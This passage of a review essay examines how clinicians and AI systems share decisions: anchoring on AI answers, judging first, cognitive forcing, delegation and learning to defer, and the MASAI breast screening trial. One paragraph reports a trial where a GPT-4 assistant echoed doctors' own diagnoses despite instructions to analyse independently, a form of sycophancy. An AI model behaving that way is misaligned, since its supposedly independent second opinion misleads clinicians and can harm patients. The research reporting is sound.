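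DisasterResponseGPT and AIDR, for example, are both decision support systems. DisasterResponseGPT uses a language model to draft response plans within seconds, and people then check the plans. AIDR is a platform that sorts social media posts during a crisis. Volunteers label a small sample, and the model learns from their labels and then classifies more posts. The volunteers' work changes how the AI classifies later posts while the emergency is still going on.

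The disaster review is also a weaker guide to practice than its subject might suggest, because Domfeh and Dancy describe some of the included studies as mainly conceptual, even though they set out to exclude purely theoretical work. They argue that rapid, ongoing emergencies may call for systems that interact continuously or take the initiative. Gomez and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on turn-taking and neglected continuous interaction. The seven patterns may therefore fit a disaster control room less well than a clinic.

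Differences in vocabulary make all these reviews harder to combine. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers had no single term for the interaction between people and AI, and that some terms had several meanings. Assisting with decisions was the most common main role of the AI systems reviewed. This fits the general picture of an AI that advises and a person who decides, but it doesn't show whether the person could reply to the AI.

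### Reading the pattern from trial records

Clinical trials are closer to practice than most laboratory experiments because they usually test a system on patients or with the people who care for them. Woolley and colleagues tried to identify the form of interaction in 15 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of clinical studies. Two human reviewers and six language models marked 29 categories as true, false or uncertain for each record.

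Their combined judgement was that 13 of the 15 trials involved AI-first interaction. Woolley and colleagues picked the 15 by hand to cover a variety of systems and include some difficult cases, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common the pattern is in trials. Their category is also broader than AI-first assistance. It covers any arrangement in which the AI produces an output and a person then decides, so software that supplied only a bone density estimate could qualify.

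The labels are uncertain. Language models gave six of the eight judgements on each trial, and in six trials their consensus on whether the interaction was AI-first was the opposite of the human reviewers'. At least four of the 13 trials must therefore have been labelled AI-first even though either the models or the human reviewers rejected that label. The models also answered "uncertain" less often than the humans did, despite instructions to give that answer when a record was unclear.

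The reviewers jointly classed none of the AI systems in the 15 trials as collaborators, even though three trials involved chatbots. The study defined a collaborator as a system that works towards a goal with a person through two-way dialogue. The result is consistent with the claim that two-way collaboration is rare, but it comes from the same hand-picked sample and incomplete records.

Human oversight was especially hard to identify. On average, only 4.1 of the eight reviewers gave the same answer about whether people monitored the AI's actions, compared with 7.6 for whether the AI was a tool. The lowest possible number was three, because reviewers chose among three answers.

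In one trial, an expert system tailored letters to parents who smoked, using nicotine exposure measured from their baby's nappies. The record did not show whether a health professional read the letters before they went out. In another, patients recovering from joint replacement received a report on how they walked and six personalised exercises. Nurses removed unsuitable exercises, but Woolley and colleagues couldn't tell whether the nurses or the AI had recommended them, and so whether the nurses were revising their own advice or correcting an AI system.

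The reviewers read only the register's entries, so these details may appear in full trial protocols or published articles. Woolley and colleagues probably also found more disagreement than they would have in a random sample, because they chose some trials for being hard to classify. But published trial reports can be incomplete too. Guidelines for reporting AI trials already ask researchers to describe how people and the AI interact. A 2022 review by Plana and colleagues found that none of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare fully met the guideline for trial reports, although many of the trials began before the guideline existed.

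The reviewers answered "uncertain" most often, in 47 of 120 judgements (39%), when judging whether someone had reviewed the case or decided before considering the AI's output. An entry may state that radiologists read scans "with AI support" but omit whether they formed their own view first.

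## Whether the person or the AI should judge first

Whether clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's answer can affect what they decide. Published studies use AI-first assistance more than twice as often as AI-follow assistance, but there is a familiar argument for making the clinician go first. It rests on three claims:

1. Seeing the AI's answer early pulls a person's judgement towards it.
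2. Recording a judgement beforehand weakens the pull.
3. A weaker pull leads to better decisions.

Experiments give good evidence of the pull, but much less evidence that weakening it improves decisions.

### How an early answer affects judgement

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer. A clinician who would have put the chance of a fracture at 40% may start from the software's 85% and adjust only to 70%. Confirmation bias affects what she looks for next. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe it as a tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs and undervalue information that conflicts with them. Once she has read "fracture", she searches the bone for a line and may mistake a faint shadow for one. A colleague's opinion or her own first impression could also cause either bias.

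Confirmation bias might also weaken checks that people make after seeing the AI's answer. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants read answers written by GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how much incorrect suggestions mislead radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes their study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers simulated the system so they could choose when it would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of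 the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so experience mattered mainly for resisting wrong suggestions. Even the most experienced group gave an incorrect rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

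These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with having no suggestion. Some of the gap could exist because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read. The study also didn't vary when the suggestion appeared. The radiologists may have trusted the product because it had just been right ten times in a row, and that trust could also mislead someone who had already recorded a judgement.

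In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune to this effect, and the mammogram results suggest that they aren't.

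### What happens when the person commits first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-rays. The other eight made provisional diagnoses, clicked a button to see the AI's output, and could then revise their diagnoses. The AI gave a confidence value for each finding, with a red triangle if the value was 60% or higher.

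This threshold helps isolate the AI's influence, because findings that the AI rates at 59% and 60% should look much alike on the X-ray, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 percentage points. For those who judged first, the rise was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They had settled nearly all their answers before any triangle appeared, so most of their rise probably reflects how visible the findings were. That leaves roughly 13 points as the triangle's effect on the group that saw it early.

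Seeing the AI's flag immediately made less difference for findings that needed urgent care, where mistakes would be more serious. Radiologists reported 67% of these flagged findings if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they judged first. For flagged findings that were not critical, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is less reliable than the planned ones. They suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings.

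The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, about 5% of the cases where they and the AI initially disagreed. Of these revisions, 65 moved towards the AI's answer. With so few revisions, the group's accuracy can't have changed by more than 0.7 percentage points. Judging first removed nearly all of the AI's influence, including the useful part.

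Fogliato and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. People are also reluctant to reverse decisions they have invested in, and confirmation bias can make them discount evidence against those decisions. AI-follow assistance therefore keeps a clinician from starting with the AI's answer, but her own initial judgment, such as "no fracture", becomes an anchor instead.

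The screen design may also have contributed, because all 33 findings were set to "no" by default and a radiologist could leave many of them unchanged without forming a view of each. Radiologists who judged first also often spent little time on the AI's output once it appeared.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

A recorded first judgement also lets researchers measure how far the advice moved each person. For numerical answers, a common measure is the weight of advice:

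weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose someone estimates a quantity at 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 140. The weight of advice is (140 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.4, so the person moved 40% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If the final answer were 90, the weight would be −0.1, because the person moved away from the advice. The weight is undefined if the advice matches the initial estimate, because the formula would divide by zero.

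The same formula would apply to the clinician if she gave probabilities. If she starts at 40%, sees the software's 85% and ends at 58%, her weight of advice is again 0.4. When a person and the software disagree on a yes-or-no answer, the weight can only be 0 or 1, so researchers count how often people switch to the software's answer.

The weight of advice measures how far advice moves a person's estimate, not whether the estimate becomes more accurate. A person who moves from 100 to 140 after receiving advice of 200 has a weight of 0.4, whatever the true quantity is. That move cuts the error from 100 to 60 if the true quantity is 200, but raises it from 10 to 30 if the true quantity is 110.

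*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* had ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations without AI and then reassess them with it, so their first judgements could be compared with their revised ones. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. The share of suspicious breasts they identified rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, judged against a consensus of experts, while their agreement with the experts on the other breasts stayed stable.

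Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these residents revised enough to benefit, perhaps because they were still in training. But they also looked at every examination twice, so some of the gain could come from the second look. Separating the two effects would require a group that reassessed the images without AI.

Asking for a first judgement also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. AI advice had almost no effect on the veterinary radiologists who judged first, but it did affect the other group, who saw it early. A weight of advice measured with AI-follow assistance may therefore understate the AI's influence in a hospital where clinicians see its answer immediately.

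### Making people wait, commit or ask

Asking people to make a judgement before they see the AI's answer is one form of cognitive forcing, which predates AI assistance. Doctors have used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick, habitual decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 participants recruited online.

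Participants saw pictures of meals and, for each one, had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with or without a confidence value. Others, in the forcing designs, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, made their own decision before seeing it, or clicked a button to request it. The remaining participants worked without AI. Most of the results group the two immediate designs together and the three forcing designs together.

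| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance, meals where the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%. But participants with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from those suggestions. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be chance.

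The experiment gives little support to judging first in particular, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Waiting or clicking a button may work about as well. The results also cast doubt on how much protection a first judgement offers. Without AI, participants chose the right ingredient on 49% of the difficult meals. If those who decided first began at about that level and ended near the 27% average for forcing, many of them recorded a right answer and then changed it. These laypeople, working on an unfamiliar task, seem to have abandoned their first judgements much more easily than the radiologists did.

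Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among participants high in this trait. Among those low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. The benefit was unequal mainly in this harder part of the task. For the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

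Users' ratings showed a modest trade-off. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. Across participants, greater trust and preference were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by asking clinicians which version they liked might therefore pick one that makes the AI's errors harder to catch.

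The veterinary radiologists had similar preferences. Those who saw the AI's output from the start called it useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% for those who judged first, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The order made no clear difference to how long they took.

### How fewer followed errors can mean more errors overall

Cognitive forcing hardly changed participants' accuracy across all the meals. They did much better with it on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse on the three quarters where it was right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose the right ingredient roughly 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

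The same trade-off appears in Fogliato and colleagues' results for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. When the AI was right, radiologists were right 96% of the time if they saw its output immediately and 94% if they judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. To see how these rates combine, suppose the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 findings:

| Errors per 1,000 findings | AI's output shown immediately | Radiologist judges first |
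|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as the AI (out of 50) | 19 | 17 |
| Right AI answer rejected (out of 950) | 38 | 57 |
| Total | 57 | 74 |

Having the person judge first prevents two errors of over-reliance and adds 19 of under-reliance. With these rates, the two orders are equally accurate when the AI is right two thirds of the time, and having the person judge first is better only if the AI is less accurate than that. The more accurate the AI is, the more a procedure must improve people's handling of its errors to make up for any right answers they reject. At 95% accuracy, a procedure must gain 19 points when the AI is wrong to offset each point it loses when the AI is right.

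The calculation is only illustrative because the underlying differences are small and uncertain. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% when the AI's answer was shown immediately and 90% when the person judged first, while the AI alone reached 94%. Only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%. Total accuracy also treats all errors alike, so if a missed fracture does much more harm than an unnecessary cast, a hospital should count the two separately before deciding whether the person or the AI judges first.

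Whether reducing the AI's influence helps also depends on how much weight people already give it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar on a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one measure the AI outperformed 78% of them, yet its assistance did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. For such radiologists, a procedure that further reduces the AI's influence would probably make matters worse.

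Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen (2019) found slightly better overall performance when people made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, but that a similar experiment in 2021 showed no difference between the two orders.

Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. According to Qian, it found that simultaneous review, in which clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment, produced better results than a sequential hand-off. This counts against a general rule that the person should judge first. But Qian does not say how large the difference was, and a "sequential hand-off" could cover more than AI-follow assistance, in which the person judges before seeing the AI's output.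 Studies that use different orders may also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so a randomised comparison is more informative.

### When the AI can read the person's judgement

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran such a comparison using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for collaborating on diagnoses. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers assigned 27 doctors to consult the system from the start. The other 43 first wrote down their own answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently, then compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on both. Doctors could question it before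 submitting their final answers.

Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first received an average score of 85% from blinded graders, and those who judged first received 82%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 7.6 percentage points, so either order could be better overall. The trial had enough cases to detect a difference of 10 points but could easily miss a smaller one. The doctors who judged first had scored 75% before consulting the AI, which was lower than either group's final score. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the doctors who used it.

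On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first (interval 1.1 to 16). This is some evidence for AI-first assistance, but it comes from a secondary outcome. The order also wasn't the only difference between the groups, since those who judged first saw the comparison of the two analyses automatically, while for the others it was optional.

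The doctors who judged first were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The explicit list of disagreements may have made it easier to reconsider. The task may also have helped, since a doctor can add a diagnosis to a list without admitting the others were wrong, whereas someone who has marked a finding absent can only keep or reverse that answer.

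The published version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), also reports anchoring in the opposite direction, in which the doctors' answers influenced the AI. The researchers compared the AI's supposedly independent analyses with the answers that doctors had written before consulting it. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases when it had received those answers, but in only 3% when it had received the case alone. Explicit instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers did not prevent this. Everett and colleagues relate the result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The analysis covered 58 cases, and the researchers planned it only after noticing the problem in the transcripts.

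In AI-follow assistance, a language model given the clinician's "no fracture" may produce a different answer because of it, unlike conventional fracture software. The clinician and the model then influence each other, which meets the test of mutual adjustment but makes the second opinion less useful. If the model's answer matches hers partly because she answered first, the match adds little evidence. She may still treat it as independent confirmation, which is the double-counting that Amin and colleagues describe.

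Withholding the clinician's reading from the model at first should work better than telling the model to ignore it. The software could store her reading, have the model analyse the scan, and only then show each the other's answer. This would keep the AI's answer independent of hers, but she would still have to be willing to reconsider a diagnosis she had already entered.

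## Delegation in both directions

When a clinician and an AI system both read a scan, the clinician has to reconcile two answers. Delegation avoids this because only one of them reads the scan. But someone must then assign the scan without knowing which of them would read it correctly.

### What one party hands to the other

*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes people assigning individual cases to an AI because they believe it will handle them more effectively or efficiently. An AI system can also pass cases to people, for example when its confidence is low.

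Either the human or the AI can hand over a single case or a whole class of cases. In radiology, for example, delegating scan by scan requires a judgement about each scan. If a hospital instead lets software report every wrist scan of an adult under 40, it only needs to know whether the software or clinicians do better on such scans on average, but nobody then checks whether a particular scan is an exception. The two kinds of delegation often occur together. Software can pass unclear scans to a clinician only because the hospital has already delegated the sorting of all scans to it.

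Delegation also differs in whether the person can correct the software afterwards. In blind delegation, the clinician has no chance to do so. If she receives the software's report an hour before it goes to the ward, she can inspect it and take the case back. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) defines delegation more broadly, to include adopting a visible AI answer without revising it. This definition covers the tired clinician who pressed "accept" without looking at the image. The paper contrasts delegation with consultation, in which a person takes suggestions but keeps full control of the decision.

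### Sending each case to the better reader

Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, give the usual advice, which is to allocate each subtask to whichever party is better at it. The same principle applies to single cases, with an allowance for the cost of human time. The hospital should send a scan to the clinician if

clinician's probability of error + c < AI's probability of error

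where c is the cost of her reading one scan, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong diagnosis. If 50 readings cost the hospital as much as one error, c is 0.02. Suppose she has a 10% chance of misreading a scan and the AI has a 15% chance. Her total is 12%, so she should get the scan. If her time were three times as expensive, her total would be 16% and the AI should keep it. If some errors do more harm than others, the hospital should compare expected harm instead.

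A hypothetical set of 100 scans illustrates how much delegation can improve results. Sixty are ordinary and 40 are unusual, for example because the patient has an old injury.

| Who reads the scans | Right on 60 ordinary | Right on 40 unusual | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 48 | 34 | 82 |
| AI alone | 57 | 26 | 83 |
| AI reads ordinary, clinician reads unusual | 57 | 34 | 91 |

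The clinician gets eight more of the unusual scans right than the AI would, or one more for every five she reads. Sending her these scans is therefore worthwhile as long as preventing one error justifies five readings.

A hospital can separate adults from children by their date of birth, but it can't be sure which scans are unusual until someone or something has examined them. Suppose the sorting sends a fraction m of each group to the wrong reader. Misrouted ordinary scans lower the total by (57 − 48)m, or 9m, and misrouted unusual scans by (34 − 26)m, or 8m:

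total right = 91 − 17m

This falls to the AI's own score of 83 when m is 8/17, or about 47%. Tossing a coin for each scan would give an m of 50% and a score of 82.5, so in this example the sorting only has to be slightly better than random to beat the AI alone.

The formula assumes that misrouted scans are typical of their group, which may be too optimistic. An AI system that fails to recognise a scan as unusual may also be especially likely to misread it. If the AI mistakenly kept ten unusual scans and read them as accurately as it reads unusual scans in general, the total would fall from 91 to 89. If it misread all ten, the total would fall to 82.5, slightly below what the AI would score without a clinician.

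A system could also do better than perfect sorting by group. The clinician might correctly read some ordinary scans that the AI misreads, and a system that could predict this for each scan would score above 91.

### Training a model to pass cases on

The simplest way for software to delegate is to pass the clinician every scan on which its confidence is below a fixed threshold. But this ignores how well the clinician would do. On a very blurred scan, the software might have a 60% chance of being right and the clinician only a 50% chance, so passing it to her would waste her time and make an error more likely.

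Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed an alternative called learning to defer, in which a model learns both to answer and to recognise when the person would do better. During training, the penalty for each case depends on who answers it:

- if the model keeps the case, the penalty is the model's error
- if the model passes it on, the penalty is the person's error plus a cost for passing

The training data must therefore include the clinician's own reading of each past scan as well as the image and the correct diagnosis. If those readings show that she often misses fractures in children, the model learns to keep more children's scans. Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated decision-makers, including biased ones, so their results don't show how people would respond.

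The penalty is hard to minimise directly. Passing a case is all or nothing, so a small change to the model usually leaves the penalty the same and gives the training procedure no direction in which to improve. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) solved this by treating "pass" as one more possible answer. For a wrist scan, the model divides a total score of 1 between "fracture", "no fracture" and "pass", and chooses the highest. In the basic version, which leaves out the cost of the clinician's time, the training penalty is:

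−log(score of the correct answer) − log(score of "pass"), with the last term included only if the clinician was right

The model can always reduce the penalty by raising the score of the correct answer, but raising the score of "pass" helps only on scans the clinician read correctly. Suppose that, among scans that look alike, 70% show a fracture and the clinician reads 80% correctly. The penalty is lowest when the scores are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, which gives 0.39 for "fracture", 0.17 for "no fracture" and 0.44 for "pass", so the model passes the scan to the clinician. If the clinician read only 60% of such scans correctly, "fracture" would have the highest score and the model would answer. Mozannar and Sontag proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method gives the best possible allocation.

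Later work has addressed some of its weaknesses. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed that the method can badly misestimate how likely the person is to be right, even giving probabilities above 100%, and proposed a version with more reliable estimates. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) found that earlier methods can miss an error-free allocation even when a simple one exists, and developed methods that find it. Tailor and colleagues (2024) trained models to adapt to a new person using a small sample of that person's decisions, so a hospital might not need thousands of readings from each new clinician.

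All these methods learn from past decisions, but a clinician's accuracy may change at the end of a long shift, or once the software sends her only difficult scans.

### Why people delegate badly

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared humans delegating to an AI with an AI delegating to humans, and found a large gain only when the AI delegated. Their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), describes the experiments in detail.

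In the first experiment, 449 people recruited online each classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels. Some could delegate images to an AI system. They knew its overall accuracy but never saw its answers. They earned five cents for every correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

For delegation from the AI to people, the researchers had people classify all 100 images and combined their answers with the AI's afterwards. They used the person's answer when the AI's confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the AI's answer otherwise.

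| Who classified the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

When people could delegate to the AI, they gained so little that the difference could be due to chance. When the AI could delegate to people, only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, so delegating helped even with most of the weaker participants. Accuracy was close to 89.9%, the maximum possible if the right answer were chosen whenever the person or the AI had it.

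Among the easier images, people delegated more of those that others found difficult. But among the 41 images that fewer than 70% of unaided participants got right, delegation was unrelated to difficulty. People delegated somewhat under a fifth of these to the AI, apparently at random. In the example of 100 wrist scans, a clinician who delegated a random fifth would score 82.2, barely above the 82 she would score alone and below the AI's 83.

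A second experiment with 453 people tested whether participants lacked a good strategy or were unwilling to delegate. Everyone rated how certain they were about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate every image rated below 4, and the computer did this automatically for another group. Advice raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points over letting people delegate as they liked, though this difference could be due to chance. Automatic delegation raised it by 2.7 points.

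Automatic delegation removed any reluctance to use the AI but still helped little, so Fügener and colleagues conclude that the problem was poor metaknowledge, meaning that people could not judge their own abilities well enough. Their ratings did have some relation to their accuracy. In the group that delegated freely, people were right on 43% of the images they kept and rated 1, and on 87% of those they kept and rated 4. But automatic delegation raised overall accuracy only to about the AI's own level, which implies that the AI would have done about as well as people did on the images they kept.

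The comparison favoured the AI in some ways. Its confidence values were unusually accurate, averaging 76.9% across the images, and it was right on 77% of them. Its threshold came from measured human performance, and the images came from the same collection as its training data. Fracture software used on patients unlike those it was trained on might be confident but wrong, and would then keep scans it should delegate to a person.

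Better information may help people delegate. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that AI explanations improved people's understanding of their own ability, which made them delegate more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when an explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from the person, which reduced overconfidence. *Enhancing AI Use* likewise separates how often people delegate from whether they delegate the right tasks. The advice in the second experiment greatly increased delegation without a matching gain in accuracy.

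People also have to judge how accurate the AI is. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. Someone who rated the AI ten percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next expecting it to be three or four points more accurate. People then adjusted to its actual performance at only about half the rate the evidence justified. A clinician who has found the software reliable on wrists might therefore trust it too much on ankles and be slow to notice.

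The effect of self-confidence in the experiment is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, more confident people relied on the AI less than others with the same beliefs about its accuracy, but according to its introduction, confidence didn't predict delegation once beliefs were taken into account.

### The people who receive the cases

Fügener and colleagues constructed the AI's delegation after the experiment, so no participant received a case knowing that the AI had passed it on. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) tested actual delegation by an AI with 196 participants. People performed better and were more satisfied with the task when the AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. The researchers attribute both effects to greater self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to do a task.

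The benefit may depend on how the system chooses which cases to delegate. Learning to defer can give people cases that suit them, which could make them more accurate and confident. A confidence threshold gives them the AI's low-confidence cases, which may be difficult for people too. A clinician who gets only blurred or ambiguous scans might lose confidence and would have fewer ordinary scans for comparison.

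### Delegation and advice in a quiz tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation and advice with the same participants. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams, which chose AI teammates from 16 systems and played 24 matches.

In one part of each match, a moderator read out clues that became easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and shut all its members out of the question. An AI teammate answered without asking anyone, so a team that left it active delegated to it the decision of when to answer and what to say. The team could withdraw this permission by muting the AI, which lasted for the rest of the game.

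Gor and colleagues estimated how each team would have scored if it had never muted its AI teammates. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting, and these eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if the AI hadn't interrupted first.

However, only 9% of mutings came at the best moment. 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions. The paper also reports that mutings were 3.4 questions early on average, but this can't be right if the other figures are, because the early mutings would make the overall average less than two questions early.

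These players did better than the people who delegated photographs, perhaps because their task was easier. They had to judge whether an AI was worth having for the rest of a game, not whether it would get a particular question right. They were also experts and could see the AI's mistakes as the game went on.

In the other part of the match, which used AI-follow assistance, two AI teammates gave answers, confidence values and explanations. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time, so the teams achieved synergy. Muted AI systems still gave answers in this part, so a team could stop delegating to an AI but keep its advice.

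Some of this advice worked much like delegation. In about half of the cases, teams had no initial answer or had little confidence in the one they had, and in 96.3% of those cases they adopted an AI answer. But teams still used their own judgment when the two AI systems disagreed, and the rate at which they chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

The tournament gives only limited evidence about other kinds of work. The organisers commissioned questions that exploited known weaknesses of people and of AI systems, which gave each side more opportunities to make up for the other's errors. The two parts of the match also had different questions and scoring, so comparing them can't show whether delegation or advice works better.

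### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a combination of delegation and advice in routine breast screening. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software rated each examination's risk of cancer from 1 to 10, and the rating determined how many radiologists read it. The figures below come from a safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues.

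| AI risk score | Radiologists | AI information they saw | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Score and marks on suspicious areas | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Score and marks on suspicious areas | 2,875 | 208 |

The hospital delegated one decision to the software: whether an examination needed a second reader. It did so for a whole class of cases by fixing the rule in advance. A single reader who was unsure could partly reverse the result by referring the images to a meeting of two radiologists.

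The scores and marks were advice, and a radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw the marks only after looking at the images without them. The advice was strongest for the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, where radiologists were told to call the woman back unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

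Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. The design deliberately used the influence of an early AI answer, which cognitive forcing tries to weaken.

The full trial randomised 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the AI's support and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups.

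*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which are on interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
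| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, but it didn't show a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

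The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. This concern applies most to in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 of these, compared with 45 in the other group. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of this increase was high-grade and that the lowest grade didn't increase, which makes the concern less serious.

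The trial can't separate the effects of delegation and advice because the AI group had both. Delegation reduced the number of readings. The advice probably explains the additional cancers found, since removing a second reader is unlikely to increase detection. A hospital that copied only the rule for assigning readers might therefore save as much time but find fewer cancers.

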